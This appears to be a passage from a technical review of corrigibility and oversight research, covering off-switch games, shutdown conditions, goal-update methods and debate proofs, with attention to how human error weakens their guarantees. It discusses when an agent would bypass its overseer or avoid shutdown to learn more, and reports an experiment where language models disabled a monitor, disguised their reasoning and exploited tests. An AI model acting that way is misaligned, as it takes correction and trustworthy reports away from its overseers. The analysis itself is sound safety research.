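Wängberg and colleagues also let the human's accuracy differ between good and bad actions. With false-alarm rate f and miss rate m, waiting is worth (1 − f)G − mL. (Their main theorem misprints the loss term, but the last line of its proof has it right.) Waiting beats acting when

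(1 − m)L > fG.

In the example, an overseer who never misses a harmful action but blocks more than half of the good ones fails this test, and the agent bypasses the overseer. Because the agent can choose to do this, false alarms can make the machine less safe, whereas with a safety filter they only made it less useful.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability

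π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

At β = 0 the human is perfect, and as β grows their choice approaches a coin flip. In between, they are more likely to err when the options are close in value. With β = 10, the human approves the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action 12% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 5.4. They are right 76% of the time overall, but a human with p = 0.76 in both cases would make waiting worth only 5.1.

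The two models' predictions differ much more for disastrous actions. The Boltzmann human approves an action worth −200 about once in 500 million cases, while the human with p = 0.76 approves it in 24% of cases. The Boltzmann assumption is reasonable when anyone can see the danger, but it poorly describes a reviewer who approves harmful code because the harm is hidden, since making the harm worse doesn't make it easier to find.

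If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. Waiting is better only if the human's responsiveness, multiplied by the agent's uncertainty, exceeds that loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know better.

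Designers could make the agent more inclined to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But in simulations the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### When disobedience helps

The toddler example suggests that an agent should sometimes disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a repeated game. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. Only the human knows the weights, but the robot can infer them from the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. With a noisy human, the robot eventually learns the weights and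 then follows only the orders that are optimal. The more erratic the human, the more the robot eventually gains over blind obedience, but the longer it takes to learn the weights.

This result treats human error as noise that averages out. If the person makes the same mistake every time, the robot will copy it, as the agents that learn from a mentor do.

Milli and colleagues also test robots with wrong models. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights takes the same actions even if it has the wrong β. The robot that would be optimal under a correct model is not robust in this way. Leaving out a feature the human cares about is a more serious error, because the robot then obeys too little and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often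 it would have chosen the same action after seeing a single order. If the match is poor, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but that people should sometimes refuse to accept its non-compliance because machines can be wrong too.

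### An agent with the wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives counterexamples in which the human is almost always right and the agent is wrong. In one, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent then prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so the human can't change its choice by telling it θ. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. The outcome in every other case is worth at most 2, so the game's expected value is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, whatever the human does.

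Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it for the same reason. If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can get an expected value of 0.9, as long as the agent can't avoid the state in which the command works.

Carey's examples use a faulty reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would have the same effect. In the earlier example, if the agent wrongly puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 20%, then G = 9.9 and L = 0.2, and the threshold for p rises from 67% to 98%. The agent then acts without waiting for a human who is right 90% of the time, even though, at the true chance of harm, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6.8.

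The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would catch some of these errors. Carey describes one it would miss, in which the agent models a good action and a bad action as the same action. The agent predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial, so it passes its own test and then performs the bad action every time.

One reply is that any design fails if the programmers make certain mistakes. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but would prefer to rely on a small shutdown module that engineers can verify. The off-switch theorem, by contrast, applies only if the prior, the reward model and the agent's categories of action are all sound. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues see the agent's behaviour as a feature, while Carey sees it as a bug.

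### Fully updated deference

A related objection applies even without a programming error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research programme of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

The LessWrong page *updated deference* considers an agent that is unsure which of three utility functions is correct and believes that humans know. The agent may accept shutdown because humans will pursue the right function, while it might pursue the wrong one. But it would do better to watch the humans until it knows which function is right and then pursue that function itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach this point, it also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on what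 it learns later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this gap in their own game, where the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had other sources, they wrote, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

The page describes two possible repairs. Designers could make human behaviour uninformative about the right utility function, but that removes the agent's reason to defer to humans. They could instead make the agent's uncertainty impossible to resolve, but the agent would then average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

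One objection is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need an off switch. The page largely accepts this, since a prior that reliably led to the right values would solve most of the alignment problem, but nobody knows how to write such a prior. An agent that believes the chance of harm is 1% will defer only to a human who is right at least 98% of the time, whether or not that belief is correct. People can't tell the two cases apart from the outside, and they want the off switch for the case where the belief is wrong.

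### Listening without deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. The first is that the agent might not value information. The off-switch theorem resembles Good's 1967 result that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That result assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally avoid information, because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should give some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth accepts that it is reasonable to say engineers shouldn't build agents with unusual attitudes to risk, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and may want machines that share their attitude.

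The second reason is human error. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. This agrees with the formula above, since G = 40.5 and L = 0.5 give an accuracy threshold of 98.8%.

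Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring to Alice from listening to her. An assistant that hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself is never worse off for asking. But if 2% of her answers are misleading, it will book the hotel even after she says no.

Neth agrees that the assistant's choice looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable, but the game was supposed to spare designers from having to get the prior right. Neth also doubts that such cases will be rare, since misleading signals seem common, and adds that one failure could be irreversible, as with a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

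The formula is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that takes a possible catastrophe seriously has a large L, and if L exceeds G it will not act on its own, since switching itself off would be better. To choose recklessly, the agent must underestimate either the probability of the harm or its size. Neth's argument therefore depends on much the same kind of error as Carey's, although Neth shows how little human unreliability is enough to expose it.

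Designers could instead program the agent to assume that humans never mislead. Neth objects that an agent with such a poor model of people would be bad at many useful tasks. It would also treat every mistaken answer as correct.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

All of these versions assume that the human knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep both players rational, with the same goal. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

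| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4. This is the best the pair can do, so even a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human.

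The reason is that the human's accuracy depends on the type of code. The human judges both versions of the modern code correctly but both versions of the legacy code incorrectly, refusing the one that would work and approving the one that would fail. The human's accuracy p is 1/2 over all four cases, but the assistant can tell whether it is 1 or 0 in each case.

If the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, there is an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always waits. However, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking when the human sees the whole number. If the assistant does wait, the human can then infer that the code is of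 the other type and use the full version number to block only the one disastrous combination.

Allowing more communication can also make the assistant defer less. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But when it has a limited set of messages, adding one more message can change its behaviour from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues also consider a less sophisticated human, who infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait. Giving this human more information can make the pair worse off, which may give the assistant a reason to keep the human less informed. Throughout, they assume that asking carries no penalty. If it does, the agent asks only when the advantage of waiting exceeds the penalty. In the earlier example with p = 0.7, that advantage is just 0.4.

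### Several agents and one human

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the model to two agents. In one version, a defender protects a computer network against an adversary and can ask a human which of two moves to make. The human picks the better move with probability p. If p = 1, any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs gives the defender a reason to ask. If p = 1/2, asking is never better than acting alone. If p = 0, the human always picks the worse move, so the defender never asks.

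The defender still asks in the region of human rationality between these points. Averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-move games, this region is roughly a triangle, because the amount of human error the defender tolerates grows almost in proportion to its uncertainty about which game it is playing. The single-agent formula has the same shape when gains and losses are equal. With three moves, the region's boundary is curved. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect agents to ask less as the number of moves and adversaries grows, because they then learn less from the human's answer.

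When both agents can ask, an agent can instead become *more* inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational. This happens for some beliefs when the agents are unsure whether each has a best move regardless of what the other does, or whether each one's best move depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. A designer therefore can't assume that more rational overseers always get more requests. The model also assumes the human follows a fixed strategy, with the same p however many agents are asking.

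### Counting the error twice

In the off-switch game, human error makes the outcome worse when the agent asks, and it can also stop the agent from asking. Suppose a designer measures the overseers in the first example and finds that they are right 90% of the time. One proposal in five is harmful and the overseers miss a tenth of those, so the designer calculates a 2% chance of harm. This is correct only if the agent waits for the overseers. If the agent believes they are right only 60% of the time, it acts without asking, and the chance of harm is 20%.

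Even when the agent knows the true p, a small change in p can greatly change the chance of harm. At p = 0.67 the agent waits, and the chance of harm is 6.6%. At p = 0.66 it acts, and the chance is 20%. This drop in p triples the chance of harm but lowers the agent's expected payoff only from 4.04 to 4.

Some designs have the agent wait whatever p is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, ranks shutdown strictly above the task. If the human is right 60% of the time, such an agent would earn 3.2 instead of 4 and cause harm in 8% of cases instead of 20%.

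## Shutdown guarantees that need a vigilant human

An agent that always waits for its overseers can't bypass them even if they are unreliable, but the outcome still depends on what they decide. Research on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers, has mostly focused on the agent. The theorems that guarantee a good outcome also depend on strong assumptions about the human.

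### What corrigibility asks of the agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term with a three-step model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for the task, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a function U that meets five conditions:

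1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. U gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Conditions 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button. If shutting down after a press is worth only 2, the agent will give up some of the task's value to keep the button unpressed. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will try to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately do something harmful to make the programmers press the button. Utility indifference removes both incentives by making shutdown worth exactly 10, but Soares and colleagues found no function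 that meets all five conditions.

The model represents the programmers only by the probability that they press the button after each possible first action. That probability could describe an attentive expert or a coin toss. None of the five conditions depends on whether a press is justified, so an agent can meet them all while it does harm and its programmers watch without pressing the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) gives a construction that provably meets all five conditions in a large class of worlds, excluding those with forces strong enough to break the safety layer. In its running example, an agent manages a car factory, and people need six time steps to discover the drawbacks of petrol cars and press a button to end their production. An agent that doesn't interfere builds 60 petrol cars in the meantime. Holtman warns that people might not survive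 the discovery of a flaw in an agent's goals, so corrigibility doesn't remove the need to choose those goals carefully.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add the human's utility U to the model, which lets them ask whether the human ends up better off. In their shutdown problem, the agent makes a decision D₁, the human makes a request H, the agent makes a second decision D₂, and the system either shuts down or continues, which is the outcome S. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and any sub-agents have shut down.

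The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The user is equally likely to value the conversation at +1 or −1, and ending it is worth 0. The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate the user, which reverses the user's request, and then whether to obey the request. If it obeys without manipulating the user, the user's expected utility is 1/2.

Let x be everything the human can observe when deciding, and U_{S=0} the utility the human would get if the system shut down. Carey and Everitt define three conditions.

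Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Vigilance: if E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x], then H = 0.

Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The "do" in the first formula means that the request is imposed from outside, so the agent must be ready to shut down even when this human would never ask. Vigilance requires the human to request shutdown whenever continuing is worse than stopping, given the information they have. Without caution, an agent could run a hospital's ventilators in a way nobody else could take over, which would give even a vigilant human good reason to leave it on.

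Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and also ensures that the human is vigilant with probability one. They prove that the human's expected utility is then at least zero. The proof divides the observations into a set A, where vigilance calls for a shutdown request, and all the others:

E[U] = Σ_{x in A} P(x) E[U | x] + Σ_{x not in A} P(x) E[U | x].

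For x in A, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so E[U | x] equals E[U_{S=0} | x]. For any other x, E[U | x] is at least E[U_{S=0} | x], by the definition of A. Putting E[U_{S=0} | x] into both sums gives

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

As with a safety filter, the guarantee breaks only when the human fails to request a needed shutdown, not when they raise a false alarm. Someone who requests shutdown every time counts as vigilant, but the theorem then guarantees only the value of shutting down.

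### What a vigilant human has to know

Vigilance is a more demanding requirement than it sounds. The human only has to act correctly on the information they have, but Carey and Everitt calculate the expected utility under the agent's actual policy, including the agent's later actions, and the human may know little about that policy.

Suppose an agent submits changes to a program and a person reviews them. A harmless change is worth 10 and a change with a hidden back door is worth −1,000, but the reviewer can't tell them apart. If the agent hides a back door in 0.5% of its changes, approving a change is worth 9.95 − 5 = 4.95 on average, so a vigilant reviewer may approve every change, including those with back doors. If the agent hides one in 2% of its changes, approving is worth 9.8 − 20 = −10.2 on average, so a vigilant reviewer has to shut the agent down, even though the code looks the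 same.

A reviewer who overlooks nothing in the code can therefore still fail to be vigilant by misjudging how often this agent cheats. A reviewer who doesn't know how often it cheats can be sure of being vigilant only by requesting shutdown every time. Carey and Everitt note that the more the human knows about the agent's future policy, the fewer shutdown requests they need to make to be vigilant.

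Vigilance is also defined only in terms of the overall balance of good and bad. In one example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human can leave it running as long as the cure outweighs the manipulation.

The theorem would be easier to apply if it didn't depend on the human. Carey and Everitt define a "shutdown aligned" agent as one that shuts down whenever a vigilant human would want it to, with or without a request. Together with caution, this also guarantees non-negative expected utility. But a shutdown-aligned chatbot can manipulate the user into requesting the opposite of what they otherwise would, and then do the opposite of what they ask. The user gets the right outcome only because of how the chatbot was designed, and has no real control over it. If the user's values change so that they just want the chatbot to obey,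 this policy gives them a utility of −1, while shutting down gives 0.

### Why the probability has to be one

Carey and Everitt make this idea of control precise with a property called non-obstruction, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. Imagine that the human's values change, along with their behaviour. An agent is non-obstructive if, after every such change in a given set, having it around is still at least as good for the human as shutting it down:

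E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

Theorem 14 states that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if it introduces no new lapses, so the theorem excludes the case in which the human stops paying attention after a change of mind. The theorem doesn't require caution, because an agent that has made itself indispensable still does better than shutting it down would.

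One direction of the proof is nearly the same as the argument above. The other shows why even a small lapse breaks the guarantee. Suppose that, under some agent, the human fails to be vigilant with positive probability. We can change the human's utility function to equal −α whenever the agent keeps running in a situation that called for shutdown, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The human behaves as before, so lapses are just as frequent, but each now gives a utility of −α. By making α large enough, we can push the expected utility below any given number.

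For example, suppose the lapse happens once in a million cases and the human gets a utility of 10 in all the others. With α = 20 million, the expected utility is about 10 − 20 = −10. Carey and Everitt conclude that under any weaker requirement, a human with some possible set of values would lose by failing to control the agent.

That conclusion depends on allowing every possible utility function, including those with enormous losses. It doesn't show that a rare lapse is disastrous for a person whose losses have a known limit.

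### An algorithm that needs the answer in advance

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm for building a shutdown-instructable agent. The agent maximises a task reward with obedience, caution and vigilance as hard constraints. If any policy satisfies all three, the algorithm finds one, essentially by definition.

They then raise a serious objection to it. The algorithm can't check the vigilance constraint without determining when continuing is worse for the human than stopping, which requires the human's utility function. Caution requires it too. But if designers had that function, they could build an agent that maximises it directly, and would have much less need for a human with a shutdown button. Corrigible agents were meant to remain safe when designers get the utility function wrong.

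The algorithm also requires the probability of a lapse under every policy the agent might adopt, and therefore a model of how this person reacts to each policy. Carey and Everitt analyse earlier methods that remove the agent's incentive to influence the button, but their theorems about those methods assume that such an agent leaves the human vigilant.

They suggest approximations that don't require the full utility function. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, an agent could learn to spell out the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lying. They expect some existing methods to fall short because ensuring vigilance with probability one is so strict a requirement. They leave open whether a method could come close enough to be safe in practice.

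### Five utilities in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference part of the agent's own utility, so that the agent doesn't need to know whether the human is vigilant. The setting is an off-switch game in which the agent can also send messages, and its utility has five parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
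| U₂, access to the switch | minus the change in the predicted probability that the switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, low impact | minus the average change in a set of side measures, compared with doing nothing |
| U₅, task | the human's utility from the outcome, between −B and B |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive and decrease in that order, with large enough gaps between them:

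α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c_min|.

Here |c_min| is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The gaps make the sum behave like a strict ranking, so no gain on the task can offset a loss of deference.

Under the first theorem, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. It waits because the worst case of waiting still scores higher than the best case of acting or switching itself off. For example, with B = 10, |c_min| = 1 and weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, an agent that waits but also lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task outcome scores 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. An agent that acts or switches itself off scores at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11, even if it tells the truth, has no impact and gets the best task outcome.

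The human's decision affects this comparison only through the task utility, which is too small to matter. According to the paper, the theorem therefore holds for a human of any accuracy p. This includes p = 0, so the agent defers just as reliably to a human who is always wrong.

In the original off-switch game, an agent that knows its action is harmful switches itself off. In the single-round version of this design, switching itself off earns −1 for deference, so the agent proposes the action and waits for the human's decision. It can send a truthful warning if that doesn't count as high impact. But if the human still approves 10% of harmful actions, the agent knowingly carries out 10% of the harmful actions it proposes.

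### Human error is missing from the bound

The paper proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. In its example of a corrigible agent that does harm, going ahead is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human always approves. The agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and goes ahead, so the outcome is worth −2. The example violates vigilance, and it also violates caution because switching off is worth less than 0. If switching off were worth 0, the human's mistake would cause the whole loss.

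A separate proposition, whose proof cites Carey and Everitt's theorem, states that the human's expected task utility is at least zero. It assumes caution and that the human switches the agent off with probability one whenever continuing has the lower expected value. The result about benefit therefore excludes any human who sometimes approves an action they should have stopped, even though the result about waiting covers every p.

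The next theorem allows for imperfect learning. Let ε combine the errors in the agent's learned utilities with the errors in its planning. The theorem defines a failure as any case in which the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. It shows that

P(failure) ≤ Cε and E[U₅] ≥ −BCε,

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. Every failure on the list is the agent's. A human who approves a harmful action after an honest, low-impact request doesn't count as a failure.

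Human error could still affect the bound through g, the average task utility in cases without a failure. If overseers make enough mistakes, g is negative. But the proof sets the minimum of g to zero "by the Vigilance assumption", so the final bound has no term for human error.

In a small example, the agent is perfect, so ε = 0 and the theorem guarantees an expected utility of at least zero. Its proposed action is always worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. If the human wrongly approves the action 2% of the time, the expected utility is −0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the human isn't vigilant, but engineers who used the formula with measured values of ε would miss the whole loss.

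The version for many rounds guarantees benefit only if g is at least B, the upper bound on task utility. The human would therefore have to receive the best possible outcome in every round, and even then the permitted error is zero. The condition is this strict because the proof allows for immediate shutdown being worth B per round. Fixing the value of shutdown at zero would avoid the problem, but g would still have to be non-negative, which again depends on the human.

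This version also needs each safety margin to exceed the largest possible effect on later rewards. According to the appendix, the discount factor can be at most 1/3 unless designers clip the rewards. The required order of the weights appears to lower this limit below 1/10, so a reward one step ahead would count for less than a tenth of an immediate one.

The many-round model includes a number between 0 and 1 for how much control people have lost, which rises as the agent takes risky actions. If the agent never fails, the probability that this number exceeds λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, this bound is 99.6%, which rules out almost nothing. The modelled human also doesn't become any less vigilant as the number rises.

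### A bound with human error in it

Neither paper gives a bound with a term for human error, but a short derivation produces one after a small correction to the set A. In Carey and Everitt's definition, E[U | x] is the expected utility in actual play, including the human's response. If the human requests shutdown and the agent obeys, actual play *is* shutdown, so continuing can't look worse than shutdown and A is empty. Their proof still holds, but a bound that allows for misses has to compare letting the agent continue with stopping it.

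Let U_go be the utility if the human lets the agent continue, and let A now be the set of observations x for which E[U_go | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x]. Let L be the largest expected loss from continuing at any observation in A, and let η be an upper bound on the probability that the human misses such an observation. Assume that the agent is obedient and that the human's choice carries no information about the outcome beyond what x contains.

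At an observation in A, the human misses with some probability m(x) ≤ η, so

E[U | x] = (1 − m(x)) E[U_{S=0} | x] + m(x) E[U_go | x] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | x] − ηL.

At any other observation, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so neither choice by the human brings the expected utility below that of stopping. Averaging over all observations gives

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − η · P(A) · L.

Suppose 5% of cases call for shutdown, the human misses at most 2% of those, and continuing is at most 1,000 worse than stopping. The shortfall is then at most 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1. When η = 0, the bound reduces to Carey and Everitt's theorem. If L has no limit, no positive η gives a guarantee, as their construction with α shows.

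A shortfall of 1 may be acceptable if the agent does enough good in other cases. Suppose continuing is better than stopping by an average of 2 in the other 95% of cases, and the human blocks 10% of those by mistake. The gain is 0.95 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.71, which is more than the shortfall of 1, so the agent is still worth having. False alarms reduce this gain but don't affect the lower bound. The comparison has the same form as the value of waiting in the off-switch game.

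For very large losses, the bound requires a miss rate too low to test easily. If L is a million, keeping the shortfall at 1 requires a miss rate of at most 0.00002. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would have to give the overseers about 150,000 independent dangerous cases and see no misses. The cases would also have to resemble those the agent will produce, since an average miss rate on easier ones is weak evidence about η.

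The bound also depends on the assumption about information, which Carey and Everitt's model satisfies automatically because any randomness in the human's choice is independent of everything else. In practice, people tend to miss what is well hidden, and hidden harm may be worse than visible harm. Suppose half the dangerous cases are obvious and cause a loss of 100, while the other half are hidden and cause a loss of 1,900, for an average of 1,000. If the human catches all the obvious cases and misses 4% of the hidden ones, the overall miss rate is still 2%. But the shortfall is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 1,900 = 1.9, nearly twice what the formula gives if L is the average loss. Using 1,900 for L restores the bound.

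The same term can go into the approximate theorem for the five-part agent. Correcting all of the agent's failures changes the task utility by at most 2B in each case where it fails, and L is also at most 2B. With caution, this gives

E[U₅] ≥ −2B(Cε + η · P(A)),

where P(A) is the probability of a dangerous observation once the agent's failures have been corrected. With B = 500 and the same miss rate as before, better training can shrink the first term to nothing, but the human's term stays at 1.

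### Accepting updates, right or wrong

Shutdown is the simplest correction, but people may also want to change an agent's goal without shutting it down. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts such updates if they arrive through a designated channel.

The method first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that it has no reason to pay for any other way of avoiding them. It then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal *if the agent refused updates*, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting them. In symbols, the new reward for action a in state s is

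R_C = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses.

Q is the expected future reward under the original goal. The agent maximises R_C one step at a time, so it has no long-term reason to protect its goal.

Suppose a robot's expected value is 10 if it goes straight to a target and refuses shutdown, 9 if it first detours to disable the shutdown signal, and 6 if it goes straight and accepts shutdown. Under the original goal, it refuses shutdown. If engineers only forbid refusal, it takes the detour. Under the new goal, going straight and accepting shutdown is worth 10 + δ, more than any other option.

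Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the same actions would be best if updates were impossible. The agent also performs as well on the original goal as before, up to the first update request. The theorem covers goals that don't place value on the agent's keeping a particular goal, and it assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. Hudson also shows that the agent lets people interrupt an action partway through and, in an extended version, that it avoids creating agents that would resist updates. The last result assumes a list of the actions that create such agents.

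The model records only that a signal came through the designated channel, so none of the theorems concerns whether an update is right. The agent's score for an action is the same whether the update would fix a dangerous mistake or introduce one, because the score assumes that the agent refuses the update. Hudson leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. Hudson warns in the discussion that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and in the impact statement that people could use updates to make an agent serve narrow private interests. Hudson suggests limits on who may send updates and which ones they may send, but proves nothing about these limits.

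An experiment with language models shows how much such a guarantee depends on the overseer. Three models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases. When their instructions described the transformed goal, that figure fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. But they still cheated 92.2% of the time. The monitor, another language model, caught 99.9% of the cheating, so accepting correction was enough in this test. If the monitor had missed half of the cheating, models with these instructions would have cheated successfully in about 46% of cases.

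False alarms are also more dangerous when people update an agent's goal than when they shut it down. Pressing a shutdown button by mistake forfeits the benefit of the task, but caution ensures that stopping is no worse than zero on average, so the lower bound on expected utility needs no term for false alarms. An agent that accepts a mistaken update keeps running with a worse goal, and every later action may add to the harm. A bound for updates would need a second error term, equal to the probability that people change a goal they should have left alone multiplied by the harm the agent does before someone changes it back.

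## Debate proofs that treat human answers as the truth

An overseer can request a shutdown or a correction only after noticing that something is wrong. If an AI system writes a 300-page contract or a large program, no one may be able to check all of it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise such systems with a limited amount of human judgment. One of the main proposals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018. Two AI models argue about an answer, and a person decides which one wins. A judge who couldn't check the whole answer may still be able to check the one point on which the models disagree.

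### Finding the disputed step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a formal setting that later papers build on. In it, a machine M is a set of instructions for working through a question x in a long series of steps. Some steps are ordinary computation, and others require a person's answer to a yes-or-no question. The model represents this person as a human oracle, a function O that returns an answer to any question. To review a contract, M might need a lawyer's answer about every clause, which would be far too expensive for each training example.

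Debate gets the same result with fewer questions to the human. One model, the defender, writes out every step of the computation, including the answers it predicts the human would give. The other, the challenger, disputes one step. The verifier checks only that step, and if it is a predicted human answer, the verifier asks a real person.

If the defender's final answer is wrong, at least one of its steps must be wrong, and an honest challenger can win by pointing to it. If every step is right, the challenger has nothing to point to. The number of human judgments therefore stays constant however long the computation is. The honest model needs only slightly more computing time than M, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

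Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the verifier has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can perform the computation, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough: the address of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The theorem assumes that the verifier reads all of them correctly. A verifier with a 1% chance of misreading each bit gets all 23 right only 79% of the time, and one who misreads the address checks the wrong gate, where there is probably no error to find.

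### The oracle defines the right answer

The proof holds even if the human is wrong, because the theorem defines the correct answer to x as "yes" exactly when M outputs 1 using O's answers. If O is a person who makes mistakes, the correct answer is whatever M outputs using that person's answers, including the wrong ones.

Suppose one clause in a 1,000-clause contract is a type that courts always strike down, but the lawyer believes it is enforceable. The defender says the contract is sound. The challenger points to the bad clause, the verifier asks the lawyer, and the challenger loses. This outcome is correct by the theorem's definition. A model that knows the law better than the lawyer is dishonest in the theorem's sense if it says the clause is unenforceable, and training would teach both models to predict the lawyer's mistake. The mistake would persist after training, because no human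 takes part once the system is in use, and users rely on the defender's answer unless the challenger objects.

These proofs hold whether or not the human is accurate because they have a property that researchers deliberately sought. Classical theorems about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the work of a powerful prover, need a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that AI safety needs proofs that *relativise*, meaning that they work for any oracle. Such a proof assumes nothing about how the human arrives at an answer, so it applies to human judgment but can't show that the answer is right.

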